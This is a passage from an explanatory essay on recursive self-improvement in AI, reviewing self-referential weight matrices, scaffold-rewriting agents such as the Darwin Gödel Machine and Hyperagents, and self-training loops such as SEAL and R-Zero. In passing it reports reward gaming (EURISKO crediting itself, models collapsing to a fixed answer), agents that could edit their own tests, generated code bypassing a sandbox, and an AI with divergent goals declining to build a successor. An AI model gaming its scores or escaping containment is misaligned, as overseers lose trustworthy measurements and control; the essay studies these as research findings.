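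*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of current systems, lists some that edit memory entries, files describing skills or the software around the model, and others that edit a training script, the weights or the whole agent. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, distinguish improvements to hardware, learning, code and goals. They expect diminishing returns at every level, but argue that even non-recursive improvement could lead to a mild form of superintelligence. If gains at different levels multiply, a threefold improvement in each of hardware, learning and code makes the whole system 27 times as effective.

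Fixed weights presumably limit what a system can achieve with new tools, and only experiments can show how much. Training a successor removes this limit, because every weight in the new network can be different. It is debatable whether any single system improves in this case, but the same is true of a self-rewriting program, which may eventually replace all of its original code. The pace of progress depends only on whether each system is better at AI research than the one that built it.

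The premise about cost is the hardest to rebut. If an AI had to train 3,000 candidate networks at $2 million each to find one good design, a single round would cost $6 billion, and a shortage of computing power could delay the whole process. Researchers avoid much of this expense by testing ideas on small networks first. Apart from cost, an AI whose goals differ from its developers' might avoid building a successor because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals.

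### What a fixed structure can compute

Fixed systems can compute everything that self-rewriting programs can, though the sceptics' argument can give the opposite impression. The circuits in a computer's processor stay the same, yet the processor can run programs that rewrite themselves, because the programs are stored in memory.

An interpreter works on the same principle. It is a fixed program that reads the text of another program from memory and carries it out one instruction at a time. Changing that text changes what the computer does, even though the interpreter stays the same. A neural network with fixed weights can act as an interpreter if it can read from and write to a memory. With enough memory and no errors, it could run any program that a computer can run, including a Gödel machine.

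In practice, a network that carries out each instruction correctly 99.9% of the time would complete 1,000 instructions without a mistake in about 37% of attempts, and 10,000 instructions in fewer than one attempt in 20,000. It would also need far more computation than an ordinary processor. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each short piece of text it produces. If it needs one such piece per instruction, it does billions of times as much work as a processor that carries out the instruction directly. A language model with access to an ordinary computer avoids both problems by writing the program and having the computer run it.

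Fixed weights can also contain a learning rule. The network receives a series of examples and stores what it learns from them in its internal state rather than in its weights. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have studied such networks since about 1990.

A common test shows that this is real learning. Experimenters show the network pictures from five classes that were not in its training data, each with a label from 1 to 5. They assign the labels at random in every trial, so the weights cannot already contain the answers. To label another picture correctly, the network has to learn from the examples it has just been shown. Training produced the rule it uses to do this, whereas programmers chose the rule that trained the weights.

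### A network that rewrites its own weights

A neural network doesn't have to keep its weights fixed, either. In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, proposed a network that could read and change all of its own weights while running. He called the weights a self-referential weight matrix. Each weight had a numbered address, and special outputs of the network selected an address and changed the value there. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million weights, so each address would need 20 binary digits.

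Irie and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, developed a version that changes many weights at once. They started from a design in which one network, the programmer, continually rewrites the weights of another. The programmer's own weights stay fixed after training. Adding more programmers wouldn't solve this, because the one at the top would still be fixed. Their self-referential matrix avoids the problem by rewriting its own weights.

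At each step t, the matrix W receives an input x and does the following:

1. It calculates four things from x: an output y, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β. In symbols, (y, k, q, β) = W φ(x), where φ turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. It calculates its present response to the key, v̄ = W φ(k), and its response to the query, v = W φ(q).
3. It changes itself so that its response to the key becomes more like its response to the query:

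W_new = W + σ(β) (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

Here σ turns the learning rate into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a correction for each weight in the table. Suppose one number in the response to the key is 2, the matching number in the response to the query is 6, and σ(β) is 0.5. If φ(k) puts all its weight on a single position, the update changes the 2 to 4, halfway to 6. When φ(k) is more spread out, the response moves less.

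The same matrix produces the key, the query and the learning rate, so each change to the matrix also affects how it will change itself at the next step. Conventional training sets only the initial weights. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes these initial weights as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm". It uses self-modifying matrices in place of the attention layers of a Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models.

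Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, the design with a fixed programmer. In the picture tests, guessing would be right 20% of the time. The game score combines results from unseen levels of six simple video games.

| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
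| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs after a sudden switch from characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six video games | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Self-modification clearly helped in the games. The same network scored only 15.3 without it, and 16.1 with its weights reset at regular short intervals. But the advantage over a fixed programmer was small. It was greatest when the task changed suddenly, and in the games it was 1.4 points, less than the typical variation between test results. The self-referential network was also slower, running about 1,700 game steps per second compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for an ordinary network.

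These experiments are a long way from rapid self-improvement. The game-playing network had fewer than a million trainable weights, and only its memory component could change itself, while the part that processed images stayed fixed. All changes during a game disappeared when it ended, so gains could not build up from one game to the next. Irie and colleagues did not try to measure self-improvement itself, but planned to design tasks that would. They also warn that the network is not guaranteed to keep pursuing the objective it was trained for.

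The results are still evidence against any claim that a neural network cannot modify itself. They also suggest that the ability to change every weight adds little on its own, since the matrix had this ability and performed only slightly better than a system whose programmer was fixed.

### Hall's universality argument

Even if a fixed structure can compute anything, there may be a limit to what it can learn in practice. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning system can go on improving itself without limit. He calls this property universality, by analogy with computers that can run any program. It is stronger than the ability to build an equal, because people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves without either being able to go further.

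Hall first presents the case against universality. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee mind. For decades, programs designed to improve themselves stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. One was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that searched for new rules of thumb. These failures led many AI researchers to dismiss unlimited self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall also gives an argument from inductive bias, the built-in preference for some explanations over others that every learner needs. A strong bias speeds up learning but narrows what can be learned, and a bias weak enough to allow general learning makes it too slow to be useful.

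On the other side, Hall points out that evolution did not stop at single-celled life, although it also searches among possible changes and the search grows as organisms become more complex. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, yet their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, which suggests to him that modern humans have a general learning ability that other species lack.

Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. Individual scientists forget, grow old and become attached to wrong ideas. Science as a whole gets past these limits because its members have different biases, and some of those biases turn out to suit the problem. He concludes that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, and that this community would be universal.

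The example is good evidence against the idea that a fixed structure must soon reach a ceiling, because scientists' brains have kept roughly the same design for the whole history of science while their knowledge has continued to grow. It is weaker evidence for unlimited improvement, since a few centuries without an obvious ceiling do not show that there is none. It also does not show that AI systems would make equally good communities. Hall's argument depends on members who differ, and a thousand copies of one model share the same biases.

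Universality also implies nothing about speed, as Hall recognises. He calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, faster computers alone would let the same software run 1,000 times as fast, producing a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This requires computing power per dollar to double every year; if it doubled every 18 months, the gain would be about a hundredfold. Either gain would greatly accelerate research without any self-improvement, though a speed-up that takes ten years is far too slow to count as rapid itself.

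Hall nevertheless expected a slower takeoff than others imagined, because AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before the feedback could become unlimited. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has since become one of AI's strongest skills, which removes one of his reasons to expect a delay. The need for a community may not cause much delay either, since a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow.

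### Cost, predictability and generation time

Changing a neural network still costs more than changing a self-rewriting program. An AI can rewrite and test a sorting routine for almost nothing, but no one knows the full effect of a new training recipe for a leading model until after an expensive training run.

The effects of changing a network are also harder to predict. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one, but confirming a small improvement to a network takes many tests. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need to test each version on nearly 400 tasks, and a rise from 50% to 52% takes almost 10,000. These figures assume that each version is tested on different tasks, and using the same tasks for both can reduce them. A system that makes many small changes would therefore either spend much of its time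 on testing or accept some harmful changes.

The greatest difference is in generation time. A program that takes one minute to compile and test could go through about 130,000 versions during a 90-day training run. Improvement through successor training does not have to be slower by the same factor, because researchers can test many changes on small networks and combine the best ones in the next large run. If 200 changes each made training 0.5% more efficient and all of them worked together, training would become about 2.7 times as efficient. If only half of them still worked in the large network, it would become about 1.6 times as efficient.

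If an AI needs months to train its successor, it cannot go from human level to far beyond it in an afternoon by training one. The sceptics are right to lower the probability of this scenario, the most vivid one associated with seed AI. This delay counts much less against several years of progress happening within one year, because a year leaves time for a few large training runs and thousands of small experiments and changes to tools.

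## Experiments in which a fixed model rewrites the software around it

Since 2023, several groups have let a fixed model repeatedly rewrite its own scaffold, the software around it. Their experiments measure how much a model can gain from a better scaffold alone, and whether one improvement helps it find the next.

### EURISKO and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Programs that rewrite their own methods are older than language models. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat designed EURISKO to look for new concepts in fields including mathematics and war games. It stored its rules of thumb in the same form as the concepts, so a rule could change other rules or itself. One rule raised its own rating by adding its name to the list of contributors to valuable discoveries. EURISKO is one of Hall's examples of a program that stopped improving. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown traced its limits to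 the way it represented ideas. Small blind changes to a short piece of code often produced something meaningful, but in longer pieces they mostly produced nonsense.

A language model avoids much of this trouble, since the changes it proposes to a program usually make some sense. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to improve programs in a loop. They wrote a short program, the seed improver, that takes another program and a utility function for scoring it. The seed improver prompts the model several times for a better version, scores the results and returns the best one.

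Zelikman and colleagues then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced performed on a small set of tasks. The improved version wrote significantly better programs than the original improver. GPT-4's proposed strategies included well-known search methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version early on to avoid getting stuck. The loop therefore mostly applied existing ideas to its own code. Zelikman and colleagues do not consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. They also measured how often the generated code bypassed its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

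Loops of this kind need a capable model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* cites a 2026 experiment by Hui Xue and Fan Yang, who let a model design its own improvement process while it was running. A leading model did better this way than with procedures set in advance, but a medium-strength model did worse.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with coding tests. Their system starts from a single coding agent, a frozen model that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of all its working versions and repeats four steps:

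1. It picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chances rise with its test score and fall with the number of working children it already has, but they never reach zero.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature. It then receives this proposal as an ordinary programming task and adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. On the main benchmark, the most promising agents attempt 200.
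4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

To see how the first step works, suppose an agent's weight is its score divided by one plus its number of children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while a childless agent that solves 30% gets 0.30. The weaker agent is three times as likely to become the next parent.

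Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix real problems in Python projects by changing their code. Polyglot has smaller tasks in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the changes to the agents. The agents also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, but on OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot. Each run created 80 new agents.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole Polyglot benchmark. The 30.7% figure is more reliable than the 38% figure, because when a search picks the best of many agents on 50 tasks, the winner's score is usually due partly to luck. Chance alone typically moves a score of 38% on 50 tasks by about 7 points.

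The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later agents could view selected lines and replace short passages. Later agents also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the best agent did about as well as the leading open-source agent designed by people, but not as well as the best proprietary ones. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, so much of the improvement was catching up with what human engineers had already built.

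Two comparison runs tested which parts of the method mattered. In the first, only the original agent, and not its improved versions, could make changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This is evidence for a recursive effect, since better coding agents also seem to have been better at improving agents. In the second, the system kept only its latest working version. A bad change then made later progress harder, whereas the full system could return to an older agent. The full system's best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents.

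The gains also carried over to models and tasks that had played no part in the search:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 3.5 | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini instead of Claude | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

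The last gain is small enough that chance could easily produce it on a test of 200 tasks. The other three are too large for chance to easily explain, so the evolved agents had learned more than the quirks of one benchmark, although all of these tests are coding tests.

A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, with a new agent produced about every four hours. The model fees were significant. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

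### Choosing agents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's own score to predict how good its descendants will be. Wang and colleagues found that this score is an unreliable predictor. Their system, described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, instead judges an agent by how well its descendants do.

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 54 of 180, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 90 of 180. A is the better programmer, but B's descendants solve 50% of their tasks compared with 30% for A's, so B is the better agent to modify next.

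A line with few results has an uncertain success rate. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on self-modifying agents, describes a system that handles this with Thompson sampling. For each line, the system draws a random success rate from the range that fits the results so far, and it then expands the line with the highest draw. If a line has solved 90 of 180 tasks, the draws typically fall within about 4 percentage points of 50%. If it has solved 3 of 6, they typically fall within about 17 points, so a line with few results sometimes has the highest draw and is expanded again.

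Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the value from a limited number of tests, so the proof does not guarantee that it will choose well. The method outperformed earlier ones on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. An agent that evolved with the small model GPT-5 mini matched the best officially checked agents designed by people when it used the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of tasks.

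Other designs differ in which agent makes the changes or when it makes them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed the human-written procedure that turns test logs into an instruction for the next modification. This procedure is specific to coding. The method also relies on coding skill being useful for rewriting an agent, whereas an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not necessarily get better at editing itself.

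In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program that can edit all of itself. They tested the system on coding, on predicting whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper, and on writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during training. They ran every method five times and reported the median.

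On coding, the freedom to edit the improvement procedure brought no visible advantage. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which is similar to the original system's gain. The differences were much greater in the other two fields, where a higher score is better and 1 is the maximum for predicting decisions:

| System | Conference decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
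| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with instructions that people adapted to each field | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the improvement procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, complete | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from zero overstates the improvement. The first agent scored 0 on conference decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and if half the papers were accepted, guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. The fairest comparison is with the version that people had adapted by hand. The complete system had a higher median in both fields, but with five runs each the differences were not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues have therefore shown that the system can adapt itself, but not that it does so better than people do.

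Their most interesting experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. They took improvement procedures that had evolved on conference decisions and robot rewards, and applied them to a new field, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. Each procedure had 50 attempts to produce a better grader and could not change itself during the test. The original procedure made no progress in its median run. The evolved ones produced graders with a median accuracy of 0.630.

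Nearly all of this benefit came from the improvement procedure. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the procedure, the gain was 0.620, compared with 0.100 when they transferred only the part that solves tasks. The evolved procedures had gained a record of which changes had raised or lowered scores, and a memory for explanations and plans. The memory included, for example, a note that an earlier correction had made the agent accept far too many papers. Keeping such records is a general research habit, so it makes sense that it was useful in a new field. Here too, though, the first grader scored 0 because of its output format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

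A further experiment tested whether improvements compound. This time the improvement procedure could keep changing, and each run lasted 200 rounds. Systems that started with the evolved procedures reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that chance could easily explain. The earlier learning clearly helped at the start, but most of the advantage had disappeared by the end. Zhang and colleagues point out that improvements are harder to find at higher scores, which could hide a real benefit. They also state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

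The system still could not change its model, tasks or tests, or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Fixed tests limit the system but are also a safeguard, because an agent that can edit its own tests can raise its score without improving, much as EURISKO's rule did. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks from the agents, but they note that an agent could still exploit weaknesses in the scoring used during the search.

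### A criterion for when gains fade

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (September 2026), Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and two colleagues at OnCorps, an enterprise software company, offer a general explanation of why such loops level off. Gains must fade if the set of edits an agent can make stays fixed and quality has a maximum, and they can persist only if that set keeps growing.

The proof takes a few lines. Let V₀ be the quality at the start and η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on the gains in each round. After T rounds the quality is

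V₀ + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T.

If the quality can never exceed some maximum B, the total gain from the starting quality V₀ can never exceed B − V₀. An endless series of positive gains must therefore shrink towards zero.

For example, suppose an agent starts at a score of 0.40 and cannot exceed 0.90, so it can gain at most 0.50. If the first round gains 0.20 and each later round gains 60% as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 0.20 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.50. The agent reaches about 0.86 after five rounds and 0.897 after ten. The gains need not follow this pattern, but at most 50 rounds can gain 0.01 or more.

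If every round instead improves quality by at least a fixed amount c, the quality after T rounds is at least V₀ + cT, which eventually passes any limit. This requires a measure of quality with no maximum, such as the number of transactions a program handles per second. A benchmark score cannot keep growing this way, because no agent can solve more than 100% of the tasks. A growing set of possible edits does not guarantee such gains either, since each extension may help less than the last.

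Two assumptions connect this mathematics with language models. The first is that a frozen model can increase what it can do by rewriting its scaffold. For example, a test may sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, so the agent cannot tell whether its repairs work. If the agent writes a small program that isolates the fault, it can check such repairs in every later round. The second assumption is that every set of weights has a limit that the model cannot pass with any scaffold it can build. Together, these assumptions imply that a frozen model may improve in unexpected jumps but must eventually stop improving. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured either assumption.

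The second assumption is plausible for a model that can only edit its tools, but it fails if the scaffold can start a training run. Even when the assumption holds, nobody knows how high the ceiling is. The theorem is consistent with a model that stops improving after a 10% gain and with one whose scaffold eventually makes it a hundred times as productive.

The paper also proves that choosing the best answer from several agents cannot exceed the ceiling of the best single agent. "Ceiling" here means the highest quality an agent can reach on any task, so the result does not limit how many tasks a team can solve. If one agent can solve only the first 30 of 55 tasks and another only the remaining 25, a team that runs the tests and keeps whichever answer passes will solve all 55, almost twice as many as the better agent alone, without raising the ceiling.

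### Evidence from benchmark tasks and working programmers

To see whether gains fade in practice, the OnCorps researchers gave two Claude models, Haiku and the stronger Sonnet, 55 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Each run allowed up to four rounds of work on a task. With five runs per task and three kinds of feedback between rounds, this came to 1,650 runs. After the first round, the average gain in the share of tests passed fell as follows:

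| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The decline fits the theorem but does not confirm it. The researchers stopped each task once the agent had solved it and counted later gains on that task as zero, which lowers the average in every later round. The remaining tasks were also harder. And the agents were only revising their answers; none was asked to rebuild its own scaffold.

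The choice of model mattered far more than the kind of feedback. Haiku passed every test on 29–38% of tasks and Sonnet on 71–75%, depending on the feedback. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment would have needed seven to nine times as many tasks to reliably detect an effect of the size it suggested. The models tended to fail on the same tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, at least half of the 30 combinations of model, feedback and run failed, so a majority vote would not have found a correct answer.

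The second set of data comes from 401 sessions of programming with AI at OnCorps itself. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the number of changed lines fell during the session. On average, each commit was about 77% as large as the one before. Commits also shrank in 9,395 sessions by programmers from before AI tools, where the figure was 86%, so the decline doesn't show that the loop was running out of improvements. People make the big changes first and then polish, whether or not their abilities have reached a limit. Smaller commits are also weak evidence about ability because a programmer who has finished the job has nothing left to change.

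Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues therefore call their evidence descriptive. They propose an experiment that could settle the question, but have not run it. It would keep the model fixed and expand its scaffold in steps, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write and keep tools. At each level, the agent would attempt every task many times, and researchers would count the tasks it solved at least once. If this number stayed the same at every level, the added tools would not have expanded the range of tasks the model can solve.

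### New abilities or greater reliability

The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors lack that count. They kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, and scores more than doubled, but a score can rise either because the agent solves tasks that were out of its reach before or because it solves the same tasks more often. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, an agent that makes five independent attempts and always recognises a correct one will solve about 67% of the tasks without any new ability. Some of the changes in the evolved agents were of this kind. Others, such as more precise editing, may have let the agents solve new tasks.

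The difference may not matter in practice at first, since a reliable research assistant is much more useful than an erratic one. But it affects how long the gains can last. Once a model succeeds every time on the tasks it is able to solve, further progress depends on solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

The results also suggest that the benefits of a better scaffold and better weights depend on each other. In the simple original agent, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, from 20% to 19%. In the evolved agent, the same replacement raised it from 50% to 59.5%. A poor scaffold can hide the advantage of a better model, and once the scaffold is good, more of the remaining difference comes from the model. This fits the large gap between Haiku and Sonnet when both used the same tools.

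Scaffolds alone could produce rapid self-improvement only if each two-week run made the next one more productive. A year has time for 26 such runs in sequence. The 200-round grading experiment comes closest to testing this, and it found at most a slight benefit. It used a frozen model on a single narrow task, so it is weak evidence about what stronger models could do, but it does not support the idea that gains in the scaffold keep compounding. These gains can carry over to the next model, as they did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the limit on further gains changes with each new set of weights.

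## Experiments in which a model changes its own weights

A model that could improve its own weights might keep raising the limit on how much a better scaffold can help. In the experiments below, models whose structure stays fixed train on material they produce themselves. Most of the resulting changes last, unlike those in the self-referential matrices.

### AlphaZero

The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, before today's language models. It started with random weights and the rules of a game, and learned only by playing against itself. According to DeepMind, the chess version overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. About 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

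Three conditions let AlphaZero improve by playing against itself. First, the rules of its games are exact, so a computer can simulate the consequences of any move. Second, playing a game required only computation, so the system could play tens of millions of them. Third, the rules determine the winner however badly both sides play, so AlphaZero could learn from reliable results long before it played well. Its opponent was also always as strong as it was, which kept the games at the right difficulty.

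AlphaZero's gains built on each other, but its learning rule stayed the same throughout training. Its rating rose steeply at first and then flattened. DeepMind started again from random weights for each game, so nothing the system learned about chess helped it learn shogi.

### How a language model trains on its own output

A language model can go through a similar loop:

1. **Generate.** The model writes several answers to each question. In some systems it writes the questions too.
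2. **Check.** Something scores the answers. It may be a computer that runs the code, a list of known solutions, or the model itself.
3. **Keep.** The system selects the answers that passed, and often drops questions that were far too easy or too hard.
4. **Retrain.** Training shifts the weights so that answers like the selected ones become more likely. The next round starts with the new weights.

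Suppose a model solves a type of problem in one attempt out of ten. If it makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, it will solve about 650 of them at least once, and training on those solutions makes success more common. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, the same 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce no solutions to train on. Training can still reach such problems indirectly, if practice on easier ones raises the chance of solving them.

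Test-time training is a short version of this loop for a single task. A program makes variations of a few examples (for instance by rotating or mirroring a picture puzzle), and the model trains on these before it answers. This can make the model much better at that task, but it can't build on the changes to its weights because they are discarded each time.

### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write better training material for itself. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit, and trains on that list. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and the system trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to good answers.

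They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The table gives the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own statements, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by the larger model GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
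| Passage and the model's own statements, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is too small to mean much. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is more interesting, because the model learned more from the same passages. Part of what it learned from practice was to write more. Zweiger and colleagues found that asking for longer self-edits also helped, but practice still added a similar amount on top.

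Gains shrank after about two rounds. The model seems to have settled quickly on one good style, breaking the passage into simple facts. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to test, because testing it meant training and evaluating a whole model. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights chose the settings for test-time training on ARC, a set of picture puzzles. It produced five self-edits for each of only eight test puzzles. Without test-time training, the model solved none of them. The number of self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 8 of 40 before practice to 29 of 40 after it. Settings chosen by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had deliberately picked puzzles that such settings could solve.

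SEAL's score depends on questions and answers that people supplied with every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, but in both projects the model could choose only training data and settings.

### Systems that invent their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for questions written by humans. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The system then hides one of the three parts, and the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The computer checks each answer by running code, so the score is as reliable as the result of a chess game.

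The same model also earns a reward for posing tasks. If it always or never solves a task, the reward is 0. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a task that it solves in one attempt out of eight earns 0.875. This pushes the model towards posing tasks that it can solve, but only rarely.

After training on tasks it made itself instead of human examples, a 7-billion-weight model specialised in code raised its average score on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on mathematics, which it had not practised, rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. It is less clear how much of this was new ability. When Zhao and colleagues used the general version of the same model, the combined average reached about 46.8, but the developer's own instruction-tuned version already scored 46.7.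 For this model, training on self-made tasks achieved about as much as ordinary further training.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does without the computer that checks the answers. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that agree with the majority. The reward is 1 when half the answers agree with the majority, 0.4 when eight out of ten do, and 0 when all do. Of the 8,000 questions in each round, the Solver trains only on those where three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

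The *R-Zero* project page lists the average mathematics scores after each round for models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights:

| Stage | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Trained on questions from an untrained Challenger | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| After round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| After round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| After round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The first round brought 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger one's. The third round added slightly more than the second, though differences of half a point could easily be chance. After that the scores fell. Huang and colleagues found that larger models kept improving for more rounds. One with 0.6 billion weights peaked after a single round, and the 4B model peaked after three. *R-Diverse* (2026), which presents a rival method, also ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the 4B model's score dropped to 42.9,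 almost exactly where it had started. With the rival method, which discourages repetitive questions, the score was still rising after five rounds and reached 52.6.

### The gap between generating and verifying

These loops work because it is often easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Finding two prime numbers whose product is a given 20-digit number is hard by hand, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a system can generate answers and how well it can judge them. Training a system on the answers judged to be good makes it better at generating such answers.

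An outside checker, such as the rules of chess or a computer that runs code, stays correct however good the model becomes. A model that judges its own answers can also improve while it judges better than it answers, but training closes this gap. Once its first answers are as good as its judgement, selecting among its answers no longer improves it.

Another weakness of majority voting is that training on the votes can make a model more consistent in its mistakes as well as in its correct answers. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers to each question. It is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, so it averages 50%. If it takes the majority of 11 attempts, it will be right on about 75% of the first half and 25% of the second, which still averages 50%.

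A vote among a model's attempts is more likely to be right in mathematics, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the correct answer appears in 40% of attempts and six wrong answers appear in 10% each, the correct one will usually win. This is probably why R-Zero improved at first. But its Challenger learns to write harder questions, and the vote is less likely to be right on those.

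Rewarding agreement also creates a loophole, since a model that answers "0" to everything always agrees with itself. According to *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), researchers have seen large reasoning models learn to ignore the question and give a fixed answer after long training on their own majority votes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a similar failure in another experiment, where voting first improved both the answers and the votes, and then performance suddenly collapsed. R-Zero's rule of discarding questions with near-unanimous answers protects against the crudest version of this loophole.

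Models run into the same problem when they correct answers without retraining. Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection in language models cites evidence that models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a study of self-play that identifies two requirements: control over what enters the training set and a reward tied to something real. If either is missing, collapse is the normal result.

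Without an outside signal, a model can become more reliable at what it usually gets right and work out consequences of what it already knows, but it cannot learn the result of an experiment that nobody has run. AlphaZero improved a great deal just by working out consequences, but it could check every result against the rules of the game.

### Fifteen rounds of self-training

Most of these experiments lasted only a few rounds. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero and R-Diverse, for 15 rounds each on a model with 4 billion parameters. With all six, performance rose, levelled off and then declined. R-Diverse, which had shown steady progress over five rounds, had therefore only delayed the decline.

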